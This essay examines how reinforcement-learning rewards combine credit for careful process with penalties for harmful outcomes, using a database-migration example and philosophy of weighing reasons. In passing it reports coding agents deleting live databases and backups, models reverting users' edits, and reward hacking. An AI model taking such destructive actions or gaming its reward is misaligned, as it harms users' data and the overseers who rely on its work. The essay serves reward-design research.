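# Combining credit for good process with penalties for bad outcomes in the rewards of AI agents

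## Process credit, outcome penalties and the question of how to combine them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by giving it numerical rewards so that actions followed by higher rewards become more frequent. Developers now use the method on language models that act on their own, for example by writing and running code over many steps. They can reward such an agent for how it works, including the precautions it takes, and penalise it for bad results. Careful work often leads to good results, but an agent may work carefully and still cause harm, or work carelessly without causing any. A developer who uses both kinds of reward therefore has to decide how to combine them.

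### How a reward becomes behaviour

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, starts from a loop. At each step the agent observes the current situation, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation. The agent's way of choosing is its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from first action to result (papers also call it an episode, a rollout or a trajectory). The return is the total reward that the agent collects in a run:

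$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 1$, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. The goal of training is to raise the average return, which can mean giving up reward now. Bista's example is a drone that relays wireless signals. It earns the most immediate reward by hovering over a dense crowd of users, but its battery is low, so a policy with a high return sends it to recharge. Bista also warns that a badly designed reward can make the wrong behaviour optimal. This is usually called reward hacking, where the agent raises the measured reward while doing worse at what the reward was meant to measure.

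In a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of agent models, treats whatever the model writes in one go, whether reasoning or a command, as an action, and everything that happens to that text afterwards as part of the environment. Runs of these models can reach 192,000 tokens (word fragments) and thousands of actions. A single score at the end of a run that long gives very little information about which action led to it.

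A common way to turn scores into changes of behaviour is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO works by comparison. The current policy attempts the same task several times, 64 times per question in that work, and a scorer gives each run a reward. The group-relative advantage of run $i$ is then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

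where $G$ is the number of runs in the group and std is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. If a run scores above the group's average, training makes the actions in it a little likelier; if it scores below, a little less likely. So a score has no force on its own. A 3 counts in a run's favour when the other runs scored 0 and against it when they scored 5. When all runs in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and, as Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, emphasise, the rewards teach nothing.

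In this basic form, every token of a run receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a pointless step or a decisive one. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a version that scores each reasoning step and gives every token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. In a comparison on a small model, this version did better than the one that scored only final answers.

### Credit for the work, penalty for the result

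Process credit is reward that an agent earns for how it works, such as taking a sound step or a precaution, whatever the result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore trained the new model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and gave the model positive reinforcement when it did not revert them. This rewards the agent for a habit of leaving other people's changes alone, although the survival of an edit is also a kind of outcome.

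An outcome penalty is negative reward for a run that ended in harm or failure. The penalty can be fixed, as in *MAGE* (2026), a method for training language-model agents that scores a success 10, a failure -10 and a run that ends in neither 0. It can also grow with the harm. In *OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulator for robots that handle household objects, the robot loses reward in proportion to the damage it does. Robots trained there from scratch with the penalty completed a task safely over 80% of the time, while those trained with the task reward alone almost never did.

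The literature uses related terms more loosely. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* uses "process reward" to cover penalties for badly formatted tool calls as well as credit for well-structured reasoning. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) rewards the outcome and penalises actions along the way. Its agent loses points for issuing a destructive command, which a fixed rule identifies from the command and the state of the system before the command runs. This is a penalty on process because it doesn't depend on whether the command causes any loss.

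Rewards often combine credit for good process with penalties for bad outcomes. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains tool-using agents for safety by grading each run against a checklist that includes whether the agent followed a required order of steps. A run that hits the length limit before it finishes gets −0.5, regardless of how good its steps were.

### A database migration

Data loss is a realistic test case. *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, describes a server migration in which Anthropic's Claude Code ran destructive commands and deleted a company's live systems and backups. A second entry from a month later, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describes a coding agent that misread a routine task and caused a 30-hour outage at a rental-management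 platform. OpenAI now tests its models, including GPT-6 Astra, for destructive actions such as data loss.

Suppose an agent has to move a customer database to a new server. It earns one point each for making a backup, doing a dry run (a rehearsal that changes nothing) and asking the owner to confirm before the real move. A careful run includes all three steps and earns 3 points, while a careless run skips them and earns 0. The penalty for losing data is 10 points. Careful runs lose data 2% of the time and careless runs 20% of the time. These figures are invented, and they leave out any reward for finishing the migration because every run finishes it, so the reward would add the same amount to each.

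One way to score the agent is to add the credit and the penalty. Another is to cancel the credit if data is lost, so that only the penalty remains.

| Run | Share of that policy's runs | Credit earned | Penalty | Plain sum | Credit void after a loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, no loss | 98% | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Careful, data loss | 2% | 3 | −10 | −7 | −10 |
| Careless, no loss | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
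| Careless, data loss | 20% | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The rules differ only in how they score a careful run that loses data, and there they differ by 3 points. The careful policy averages 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × (−7) = 2.8 under the plain sum and 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × (−10) = 2.74 under the voiding rule. The careless policy averages −2 under both. Careful runs rarely lose data, so both rules rank the careful policy higher by nearly the same margin.

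### Three questions that the example separates

One question is what score a single run deserves, judged afterwards. Under the plain sum, the careful agent that lost the data scores 3 points more than the careless agent that lost it. Under the voiding rule, they score the same. Someone who cares about the precautions will find the equal scores harsh, while the owner of the database may find the 3-point difference irrelevant. The careful agent was also unlucky, because it did just what it does in the other 98% of its runs and only the result differed. Philosophers call this resultant luck.

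Which policy the reward makes best depends only on average reward, so a rule that seems unfair to a single run may do no damage. Whether the two rules favor the same policy, though, depends on the numbers. Suppose the steps that earn the 3 points were useless or harmful, and runs that included them lost data with probability $p$. Under the plain sum, that routine would still score higher on average than carelessness up to $p = 0.5$, but under the voiding rule it would do so only up to about $p = 0.38$. Between those values, the rules favor different policies. Under either rule, the routine could score higher than carelessness even if it lost data more often.

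*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for process rewards and outcome rewards to agree. Every policy that is best on process reward is also best on outcome if and only if, in each situation, the actions with the highest expected total process reward are among those with the best expected outcome. The total runs to the end of the attempt, so the best policy can include a step that scores poorly on its own. An agent that maximises process reward will do worse on the outcome if that reward ranks a worse action strictly first, and may do worse if it ties a worse action with a better one.

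The best policy also depends on the agent's other options. If the credit is removed and the agent can decline the job without penalty, the careful policy averages −0.2, the careless one averages −2, and doing nothing scores 0, so the best policy is never to migrate anything. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. When they trained agents with only a penalty and no reward for the task, success fell to zero in every repetition of the experiment.

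A reward that gives the right policy the highest average score can still train an agent poorly, because each update uses a small group of sampled runs rather than the true averages. Suppose a group contains two careful runs that lose no data, one careless run that loses no data, and one careless run that loses the data. Under both rules, these runs score 3, 3, 0 and −10. The mean is −1, so the careless run that lost no data has a positive advantage, and the update makes its careless actions slightly more likely. Over many groups the losses outweigh this effect, but the developer has to pay for all those runs.

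Normalizing scores within a group of runs can also remove the gap between −7 and −10. Suppose one of eight careful runs loses data. The other seven score 3, and the losing run scores −7 under the plain sum or −10 under the voiding rule. Subtracting the group mean gives the losing run −8.75 or −11.375, but dividing by the standard deviation turns both into about −2.6. Within that group, the two rules then have the same effect on training. Some developers leave out the division. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on an AI judge's graded scores, subtracts only the mean, to keep the absolute gaps between scores and avoid magnifying small variations in the judge's scoring.

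The plain sum and the voiding rule differ when every run in a group fails but some runs were more careful than others. If two careful and two careless runs all lose the data, the plain sum scores them −7, −7, −10 and −10, so training still favours the careful pair. The voiding rule scores all four −10, so the group provides no training signal. This would almost never happen at the loss rates in the example, but groups in which every run fails are common on hard tasks. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model earned no reward on 79.2% of the problems in one difficult mathematics set, and on 77.5% after a full pass of GRPO training. Li and Shi give the example of four attempts to fix a software bug that all fail the hidden test. The attempts have the same outcome, but a bonus for running the tests and a penalty for destructive commands can still distinguish them.

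Groups in which nothing goes wrong are also a problem, because runs that all get the same score provide no training signal. For a reward with two possible values, Agrawal and colleagues give the probability of this as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $G$ is the number of runs and $p$ is the probability of the better score. In the database example, with the outcome penalty as the only reward, a group of eight careless runs provides no signal about 17% of the time, and a group of eight careful runs about 85% of the time. Process credit can provide a signal in some of these cases, but only if the runs in the group differ in how carefully the agent worked.

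There are three main ways to combine the two rewards. One is to add them with chosen weights, as *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) does for mathematical reasoning with $R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$. Another is to count process credit only if the outcome is acceptable. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gets much the same effect by shifting a search agent's step scores so that no step earns positive credit when the final answer is wrong. The third is to keep the two scores separate and give harm lexicographic priority, comparing policies on harm first and using process credit only to break ties.

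## What moral philosophy says about combining reasons and praise

Moral philosophers have worked on a similar problem for more than a century. An act can be both kind and dishonest, and they disagree about how such considerations combine into a verdict on the act. They use "agent" for anyone who acts, so suppose that a human engineer moves the customer database.

### Weight, and how weights combine

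A reason is pro tanto if it has real weight that other considerations can outweigh. Keeling takes this definition from the philosopher Shelly Kagan in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*. The term describes a single reason, while additive aggregation combines the weights of a whole set of reasons in a weighted sum. The two ideas are compatible, and the additive model Keeling criticises is a sum of pro tanto reasons.

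Pro tanto reasons don't have to combine by addition, though. Heat and rain can each be a reason not to go running, but hot rainy weather may be a weaker reason than either alone because rain makes the heat easier to bear. So the claim that precautions have pro tanto weight doesn't settle what happens to the credit for them when the engineer loses the data anyway. The loss could outweigh the credit, be subtracted from it, disable it or exclude it.

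One consideration outweighs another when it has more weight, but the lesser one keeps its weight. If an agent's precautions weigh 3 and the loss weighs 10, the run went badly overall, though the same precautions would have been enough for a favourable verdict against a loss of 2. Someone can also judge that the loss matters more without being able to say how much more.

Netting adds the credit and the penalty, so both must be on a common scale. Here the sum is −7. A careless engineer who earns no credit and causes a smaller loss, with a penalty of 7, also gets −7, so the total doesn't show how it was reached.

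If the loss disables the credit, the precautions no longer count, as under the voiding rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* illustrates disabling with promises. A promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but a promise made under coercion may be no reason at all. The coercion need not itself count against keeping the promise. Other facts, which philosophers call attenuators, only weaken a reason. For example, someone's need for help may be a weaker reason to help if the trouble is their own fault. In the database example, discovering that the backup file was empty would plausibly disable the credit for making it, and discovering that it was a week old would attenuate the credit.

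It is less obvious that the loss itself should disable the credit, because the loss already counts against the run. Suppose the credit is 3 and the loss disables it only when the loss is larger. Then a loss of 2.9 leaves a total of 0.1, while a loss of 3.1 gives −3.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this kind of objection to John McDowell's view that the requirements of virtue silence any reason to act against them. On that view, a reason that is only slightly outweighed counts for nothing, so a nearly even balance of reasons becomes entirely one-sided.

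Exclusion, an idea from Joseph Raz, bars someone from acting on the credit without changing its weight. Suppose you promise your partner to spend a bonus only with your daughter's interests in mind. The enjoyment you would get from an espresso machine is still a reason to buy one, but you may not buy it for that reason. Similarly, a contract might make the engineer's compensation payment depend only on how much data was lost. The precautions then can't reduce the bill, but they remain a good reason to hire the engineer again. Exclusion and disabling both give −10 for the bill, but they differ in how much credit remains for other decisions. Raz accepts that exclusion can require people to act against the balance of reasons, which critics regard as a flaw.

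Some philosophers use "pro tanto" more strictly. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Cullity reserves the term for considerations that always count in favour of a verdict, even if they don't decide it. So if a loss can disable the credit for a precaution, the precaution is not a pro tanto reason in his sense. Cullity proposes a separate category, the presumptive reason, for considerations that normally count but don't always.

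### The additive model and its case

Keeling states the additive model precisely. Each relevant fact $i$ gets the value $x_i = 1$ if it holds and $-1$ if it doesn't, and a weight $w_i$ that is positive if the fact favours the act and negative if it counts against it. The act is permissible if

$$\sum_i w_i x_i > 0$$

Keeling uses the example of going to the dentist, where the relevant facts are whether you have a toothache and whether you have to pay. Suppose the toothache has a weight of 3 and the fee a weight of −1 (invented figures), and each weight changes sign when the fact is absent. With a toothache and a fee, the sum is 3 − 1 = 2, so you may go. With neither, the sum is −3 + 1 = −2, so you shouldn't. The model assumes that reasons are separable, meaning that the weight of each doesn't depend on which others are present. Simply adding credit and penalty relies on the same assumption.

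The model is simple, and it fits the experience of being pulled in different directions by competing considerations. Wedgwood, in *The Reasons Aggregation Theorem*, offers a more ambitious defence, which derives addition from these premises:

- Every reason for an act rests on a value, that is, on some respect in which the act is good, such as fidelity, fairness or self-interest.
- Goodness comes down to betterness. To call an act good is to call it better than the relevant alternatives.
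- Each value has an interval scale, like Celsius for temperature, and so does the overall amount of reason for an act. On each scale, an uncertain option is worth the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. All the scales use the same probabilities.
- If every value favours two options equally, there is equal reason for them overall (Pareto Indifference).
- If every value favours option A at least as strongly as option B, and some value favours A more strongly, there is more reason for A overall (Pareto Preference).

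The conclusion adapts a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining the welfare of individuals into a measure for society. The total reason against option $A$ is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \, m_i(A)$$

where $m_i(A)$ is how much more strongly value $i$ favours its best option than it favours $A$, and $\alpha_i$ is a positive weight. Wedgwood's example is a choice between two restaurants, one with slightly better food and one that is much cheaper. If food counts 1 against the cheap restaurant, price counts 4 against the other, and the two values have equal weight, the diner should choose the cheap one.

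A pair of gambles makes it easier to see why the premises force addition. Suppose that care and the safety of the data are the only two values. In the first gamble, a fair coin decides between a careful run that keeps the data and a careless run that loses it. In the second, the coin decides between a careful run that loses the data and a careless run that keeps it. Both gambles give an even chance of care and an even chance of keeping the data. Each value therefore favours them equally, and by Pareto Indifference they are equally good overall. Since each gamble is worth the average of its two results, the overall values $F$ must satisfy

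$$F(\text{careful, kept}) + F(\text{careless, lost}) = F(\text{careful, lost}) + F(\text{careless, kept})$$

In other words, care must add the same amount whether or not the data survives. The plain sum meets this condition, but the voiding rule breaks it, because care adds 3 points if the data survives and nothing if it is lost.

A defender of the voiding rule can answer the theorem in two ways. The first is to reject Pareto Indifference and hold that it matters whether care and safety occur together, beyond how likely each is. The second is to hold that precautions have no value in a run where they fail, so the two gambles differ in the value of their care and Pareto Indifference doesn't apply. Wedgwood's framework allows the second answer because it lets the value of an act in a given respect depend on all the facts of the situation. The theorem is therefore a weaker objection to the voiding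 rule than it first appears, but the rule's defenders still have to explain why a precaution should lose its value when it fails.

Wedgwood presents the premises as plausible but doesn't claim to defend them fully. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Wedgwood thinks they express the agent's own judgement of how important each value is, and that several weightings may be reasonable. Addition also doesn't require anyone to be neutral about risk. Someone may reasonably prefer 100 units of well-being for certain to an even chance of 200 or nothing. Wedgwood allows for this by letting each further unit of well-being add less to the strength of the reason.

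### Wholes, parts and contrasting cases

G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes organic unities. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives the everyday example of a knife and fork, which are very useful together but of limited use alone. A moral example comes from Kant, who held that it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. If happiness added a fixed amount of value to every whole, it couldn't make the virtuous person's case better and the vicious person's case worse.

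Brown replies that many such counterexamples depend on a careless definition of addition. Suppose the value of "X and Y" is always the value of X plus the value of Y. If X and Y are the same claim, the value of X must equal twice itself, so everything is worth zero. The mistake is to count overlapping parts twice. Brown's corrected rule adds to X only the part of Y that doesn't overlap with it:

$$v(X \text{ and } Y) = v(X) + v(\text{not-}X \text{ or } Y)$$

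This rule is consistent with Kant's view, but also with almost any other assignment of values to complete situations. It can even reproduce the voiding rule's scores of 3, 0 and −10. One way is to assign −8⅔ to the claim "this was not a careful run that kept the data", −5⅔ to the claim "this was not a careless run that kept the data", and 4⅓ to each of the corresponding claims about careful and careless runs that lost the data. The last three claims are true of a careful run that kept the data, so its score is −5⅔ + 4⅓ + 4⅓ = 3. The sums for the other three kinds of run also match the voiding rule.

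Brown concludes that additivity is a significant claim only where parts can exist on their own, as a pedal can exist without a bicycle. Features of a run can't exist on their own, because any run that loses data is also either careful or careless. So we learn very little about a scoring rule by finding some way of dividing up the run that makes the rule additive. The plain sum is more specific, since it requires care to earn the same 3 points in every kind of run.

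In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objects to how people argue for such claims. They test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels, for example, compared a man who drowns his young cousin with a man who intends to do so, finds the cousin already drowning and lets it happen. Neither seems worse, and Rachels inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan objects that this inference assumes a factor that matters anywhere must make a difference in every such pair. That assumption rests on another, that an act's moral status is a "net balance or sum" of separate contributions.

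According to the same entry, the contributions might multiply instead of adding up, so adding them needs a justification. The voiding rule in effect multiplies the credit for precautions by 1 if the data survives and by 0 if it doesn't. Under that rule, care earns 3 points in successful runs and none in failed ones, so an owner who compared only one kind of run would be wrong to infer that care earns the same in the other.

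### Weights that change with context

Jonathan Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) defends holism about reasons, the view that the same consideration can be a strong reason in one context, a weak one in another, and no reason or an opposing reason in a third. Someone's enjoyment of an activity is normally a reason to help them do it, but it may be a reason not to help if the activity is humiliating people. Dancy objects that the additive model treats each reason as having a fixed weight regardless of what it is combined with, like butter on a kitchen scale.

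Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, accepts holism but denies that it rules out adding up the weights of reasons. Physical weight also depends on context, since a phone weighs less in space than on Earth, but the weights of objects in the same place still add up. Tucker gives each consideration a default weight, which it has apart from any context, and an embedded weight, which it has in a particular context. Tucker adds only the embedded weights, which can differ from the default weights because of disablers and attenuators or their opposites, enablers and amplifiers.

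Tucker's main evidence for holism is partiality. Most people think that a man may save his wife rather than two strangers. Tucker finds it more natural to explain this by holding that the relationship amplifies the reason her well-being already gives him than by counting the marriage as an additional reason. If the marriage were an additional reason, the husband should think that her well-being alone would not justify saving her over the strangers, but that the prospect of also losing his marriage does.

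Tucker also restricts what goes into the sum. The reasons must be basic, which excludes heat and rain. Both count against running only because they make it miserable, so the sum should include the misery instead. The weights also must not overlap. There is a reason not to shoot someone in the fact that it would cause pain, and another in the fact that it would cause severe pain, but adding their full weights would count some of the pain twice.

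These restrictions also apply to the database example. If a backup matters only because it makes a loss less likely or less serious, credit for the backup and a penalty for the loss count the same concern twice. Morally, the two can be added together only if care also matters for another reason, such as the owner being entitled to it. A developer might still use both to give the agent more feedback during training, but that would be a practical reason, not a moral one.

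In some remaining cases, basic reasons don't overlap but still don't seem to add. Suppose benefiting Bert alone has a weight of 10, as does benefiting Ernie alone, but benefiting both has a total weight of 18. Tucker answers that each benefit attenuates the other, lowering its weight to 9, so the weights do add (9 + 9 = 18).

The same move turns the voiding rule into a form of addition. The precautions have a default weight of 3, the loss reduces their embedded weight to 0, and the sum is 0 − 10 = −10. If the loss only attenuated the credit, say to 1 point, the total would be −9. Tucker's reply therefore protects addition partly by making it less informative, since the dispute between the plain sum and the voiding rule becomes a dispute about embedded weights. Dalia Drai had objected that a view like this has no principled way to assign default weights. Tucker proposes to infer them from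 acts that people already judge permissible or impermissible, much as scientists infer hidden quantities from observations. He also holds that only a limited range of contextual facts can change a weight. Without such a limit, a theorist could fit any verdict by inventing another attenuator.

### Keeling's dilemma

Keeling's own objection to addition starts from two ordinary kinds of case and doesn't rely on changing weights. In a conjunctive case, two reasons are enough together but not separately. For example, if you are meeting a secret agent in a pub and know only that she will wear a grey trenchcoat and an anti-nuclear badge, you should believe a woman there is the agent only if she has both. In a disjunctive case, either reason is enough. For example, you should believe your teenage son has smoked marijuana if he smells of it, is visibly high, or both.

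If the two facts in each case have a weight of 1 each and a missing fact scores −1, as in the additive model, the answer depends on whether the sum must be above zero or can equal zero.

| Facts that hold | Sum | Enough if the sum must exceed 0? | Enough if the sum may equal 0? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Only the first | 0 | No | Yes |
| Only the second | 0 | No | Yes |
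| Neither | −2 | No | No |

The strict threshold gives the right answers for the secret agent and the wrong ones for the son. The weak threshold does the reverse.

Whatever the weights, the additive model gets disjunctive cases wrong under the strict threshold and conjunctive cases wrong under the weak one. To get a disjunctive case right under the strict threshold, each fact alone must be enough, so $w_1 - w_2 > 0$ and $-w_1 + w_2 > 0$. Adding these inequalities gives $0 > 0$, which is impossible. To get a conjunctive case right under the weak threshold, neither fact alone may be enough, so $w_1 - w_2 < 0$ and $-w_1 + w_2 < 0$. Adding these gives $0 < 0$, which is also impossible.

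Keeling considers four repairs. The first uses the strict threshold for conjunctive cases and the weak one for disjunctive cases. But the weights are the same in both, so something else would have to determine the threshold, and choosing it by which verdict is correct would be circular. Ranking the reasons can't determine it either, because the same reasons can appear in both kinds of case. For example, a witness may have to say whether two defendants both entered a bank, or whether at least one of them did. The relevant observations are the same, but the witness needs both of them to answer yes to the first question and only one to answer yes to the second.

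The second repair adds a constant, or bias, to the sum. With weights of 1, a bias of −1 handles conjunctive cases and a bias of +1 handles disjunctive ones. The same difficulty arises about what selects the bias, and Keeling adds that nothing in ordinary deliberation seems to correspond to a bias. The third repair replaces exact weights with ranges, but then the choice between a permissive and a restrictive decision rule reproduces the dilemma. The fourth gives a missing fact a value of 0 instead of −1. Under the strict threshold, this handles disjunctive cases but not conjunctive ones.

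The dilemma is a serious problem for the claim that the balance of reasons alone determines what one should do. It matters less for someone who wants a scoring formula, who can choose a cut-off to suit the task. For some patterns, though, no cut-off works. Keeling describes a bomb that goes off only if two switches are in opposite positions, while two villains each plan to flip one. People should panic if exactly one villain succeeds, and no choice of weights and cut-off gives that result. Keeling grants that someone who defends adding up reasons can explain this case away by saying that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will explode, and that the position of a switch matters only because it helps determine whether the bomb explodes.

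### Overriding without numbers

John Horty's default logic describes how one reason can override another without giving either a numerical weight. Horty (2007), in *Reasons as Defaults*, treats a reason as the premise of a default, a rule that licenses a conclusion unless something interferes. "If it is a bird, it flies" is a default, and "if it is a penguin, it doesn't fly" is another that takes priority over it. The logic needs a set of facts, a set of defaults and an ordering that ranks some defaults above others. Given the conclusions that a reasoner has accepted so far, a default can have these properties:

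- It is triggered if the facts and the accepted conclusions entail its premise.
- It is conflicted if they entail the opposite of its conclusion.
- It is defeated if a triggered default of higher priority supports the opposite conclusion.
- It is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A set of accepted defaults is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding when one accepts it.

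In the database example, suppose the owner has a first default to approve the work if the engineer took the precautions, and a second, higher-priority default to reject it if the engineer lost the data. When the engineer took the precautions and lost the data anyway, the facts trigger both defaults. The second defeats the first and is therefore binding, so the owner rejects the work. This result is stable because, once the owner accepts it, the second default is still binding and the first is conflicted as well as defeated. The first default is also still triggered, so the precautions remain a reason to approve the work. The stronger reason to reject it outweighs them without the owner having to subtract one from the other.

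If neither default has priority, neither defeats the other. An owner who accepts either default's conclusion finds the other default conflicted, so there are two stable answers. The standard illustration is Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't, and neither rule has priority, one can consistently conclude either that Nixon was a pacifist or that he wasn't.

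In this basic logic, only a single default can defeat another, so several weaker reasons can't combine to defeat a stronger one. Ten more precautions, each with its own low-priority default in favour of approval, wouldn't change the owner's verdict. Keeling's examples are easy to handle, though. A single default whose premise mentions both the trenchcoat and the badge covers the secret agent, and two separate defaults cover the son. But someone has to write the joint default explicitly, whereas a sum can produce the joint effect from the separate weights.

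Horty extends the logic to cover exclusion and undercutting. If you seem to see a pink elephant and then learn that someone put a hallucinogen in your coffee, the experience stops being evidence of an elephant. In the extended logic, one default can support the conclusion that another is excluded, and an excluded default can't be triggered, so it provides no reason. This lets a finite set of general rules produce reasons that vary with context. Horty uses the logic to examine Dancy's step from holism to extreme particularism, the view that no finite set of principles can capture how reasons depend on context. If general defaults can produce such variation, holism alone doesn't establish extreme particularism. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a learning agent built on Horty's logic.

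### Judging the act and praising the agent

Cullity and Holton distinguish judgements about whether an action is right, whether a person is virtuous and whether a state of affairs is good. In the database example, the result is bad because the customers' records are gone. The act may still have been right, if the move was worth a 2% risk and there was no safer way to do it. The engineer may also deserve praise for being careful, although philosophers disagree about whether bad luck should reduce that praise, a problem known as moral luck. An engineer who took the same precautions only to impress the owner would have acted just as rightly but would deserve less praise.

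Heroic acts show why giving each reason a single weight may not be enough even to separate permissible acts from admirable ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* discusses a bystander who can save a child from a fire only by suffering severe burns. Suppose the reason to avoid the burns has a weight of 500 and the reason to save the child has a weight of 100. If people must do what they have the weightiest reason to do, the bystander is forbidden to save the child, which is absurd.

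Joshua Gert's solution is to give each reason two weights. The justifying weight measures how strongly the reason supports an act being permissible, and the requiring weight measures how strongly it supports the alternatives being impermissible. An act is permissible if its justifying weight is at least as great as the requiring weight of each alternative. Suppose avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 5, and saving the child has a weight of 100 for both. Staying put is permissible because its justifying weight of 500 exceeds the rescue's requiring weight of 100, and the rescue is permissible because its justifying weight of 100 exceeds the requiring weight of 5 for staying put.

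This still doesn't explain why the rescue is better. Daniel Muñoz ranks the two acts by their requiring weight, 100 against 5. Other philosophers introduce a third weight, which some call merit-conferring and others commending. On their view, how much credit an agent deserves for an act depends on different numbers from those that determine whether the act is permissible. Likewise, a total of −7 could be the right verdict on the engineer's run but a poor measure of the praise the engineer deserves.

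Wedgwood uses a single weighted sum but distinguishes the best thing to do from the most admirable. A heroic act can be the most admirable option even when the agent has at least as much reason to choose another. Wedgwood also warns against adding admirability to the sum. How admirable an act is depends on the skills and virtues it displays, so adding admirability to a sum that already includes them would count them twice. By the same reasoning, someone who has given the engineer 3 points for taking precautions shouldn't add more because taking them was admirable.

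## Adding credit and penalty in one weighted sum

The simplest way to combine the two rewards is to give each a weight and add them. If $C$ is the process credit that a run earns and $H$ is the harm it does, the reward is

$$R = w_C\,C - w_H\,H$$

The database example uses a weighted sum that adds 1 point for each precaution and subtracts 10 for losing the data. This gives one number per run, which standard training algorithms need. It can also reflect partial precautions and partial damage. An agent that takes two of the three precautions earns 2 points instead of 3, and if the penalty is proportional to the damage, losing a tenth of the records subtracts 1 point instead of 10.

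Weighted sums can train models well. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a method for teaching language models to find the best explanation of some evidence, adds a score for the correct final answer to two process scores. One measures how much of the evidence the explanation covers, and the other measures whether the reasoning connects evidence and explanation in the right direction. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the full sum had an average accuracy of 52.1, compared with 50.3 and 50.2 when the researchers left out one or the other process score. All three terms reward something good, though, so the experiment doesn't test a sum that weighs credit against a penalty for harm.

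### The break-even risk

Suppose an option earns credit $c$ for certain and has a probability $p$ of causing a harm with penalty $L$. Its average reward is $c - pL$. Doing nothing scores 0, so the option is worth taking if

$$p < \frac{c}{L}$$

With a credit of 3 and a penalty of 10, the break-even risk is 30%. An agent that has learned the best policy for this reward will migrate the database at a 29% risk of losing it and decline at 31%. Only the ratio matters, so a credit of 30 and a penalty of 100 would give the same break-even risk. When the agent chooses between two ways of doing the job with a penalty of 10, each extra point of credit makes up for 10 percentage points of extra risk.

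Researchers use similar arithmetic to train language models to decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from a scheme that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. A model with probability $q$ of being right earns $q - \lambda(1-q)$ on average by answering, so it should answer only if $q > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The scheme differs slightly from the plain sum because a wrong answer earns no credit, while the careful agent keeps its 3 points after losing the data. If the agent forfeited those points whenever it lost the data, its break-even risk would be 3/13, or about 23%.

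Supporters of the sum can see this threshold as a merit. Nearly every useful action carries some risk of harm, so an agent needs a way to decide which risks are worth taking. The sum applies the same rule to every task, and anyone can work out the accepted risk from the reward and argue about it. An owner who would accept at most a 3% risk can raise the penalty to 100.

Critics can reply that nobody knows how large the penalty should be. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) says that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer might reflect the likely real-world harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. It proposes stating the threshold in the instructions instead. A developer who picks a penalty of 10 because it makes training run smoothly has also accepted, perhaps without noticing, a 30% risk of losing the data.

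Others object to weighing good conduct against bad outcomes at all. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward cannot encode goals that involve incomparability or incommensurability. If someone thinks good conduct and lost records have no common measure, so that no amount of the first is worth any given number of the second, no choice of weights can express their goal.

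I think a third objection is more damaging, since it also applies to people who are happy to put a price on harm.

Suppose that finishing the migration earns 1 point. Without any credit for precautions, the break-even risk is 10%. With 3 points of credit, it is (1 + 3)/10, or 40%. Rewarding precautions that are meant to make the job safer therefore makes the agent willing to go ahead at four times the risk. A developer can reduce this effect by keeping the credit small. At 0.1 points per precaution, the break-even risk is 13%.

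### The argument from consistent preferences

Some theorists think a rational agent must use some kind of weighted sum. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. Harsanyi's theorem, which Wedgwood adapts to moral reasons, addresses the further step of combining several goals.

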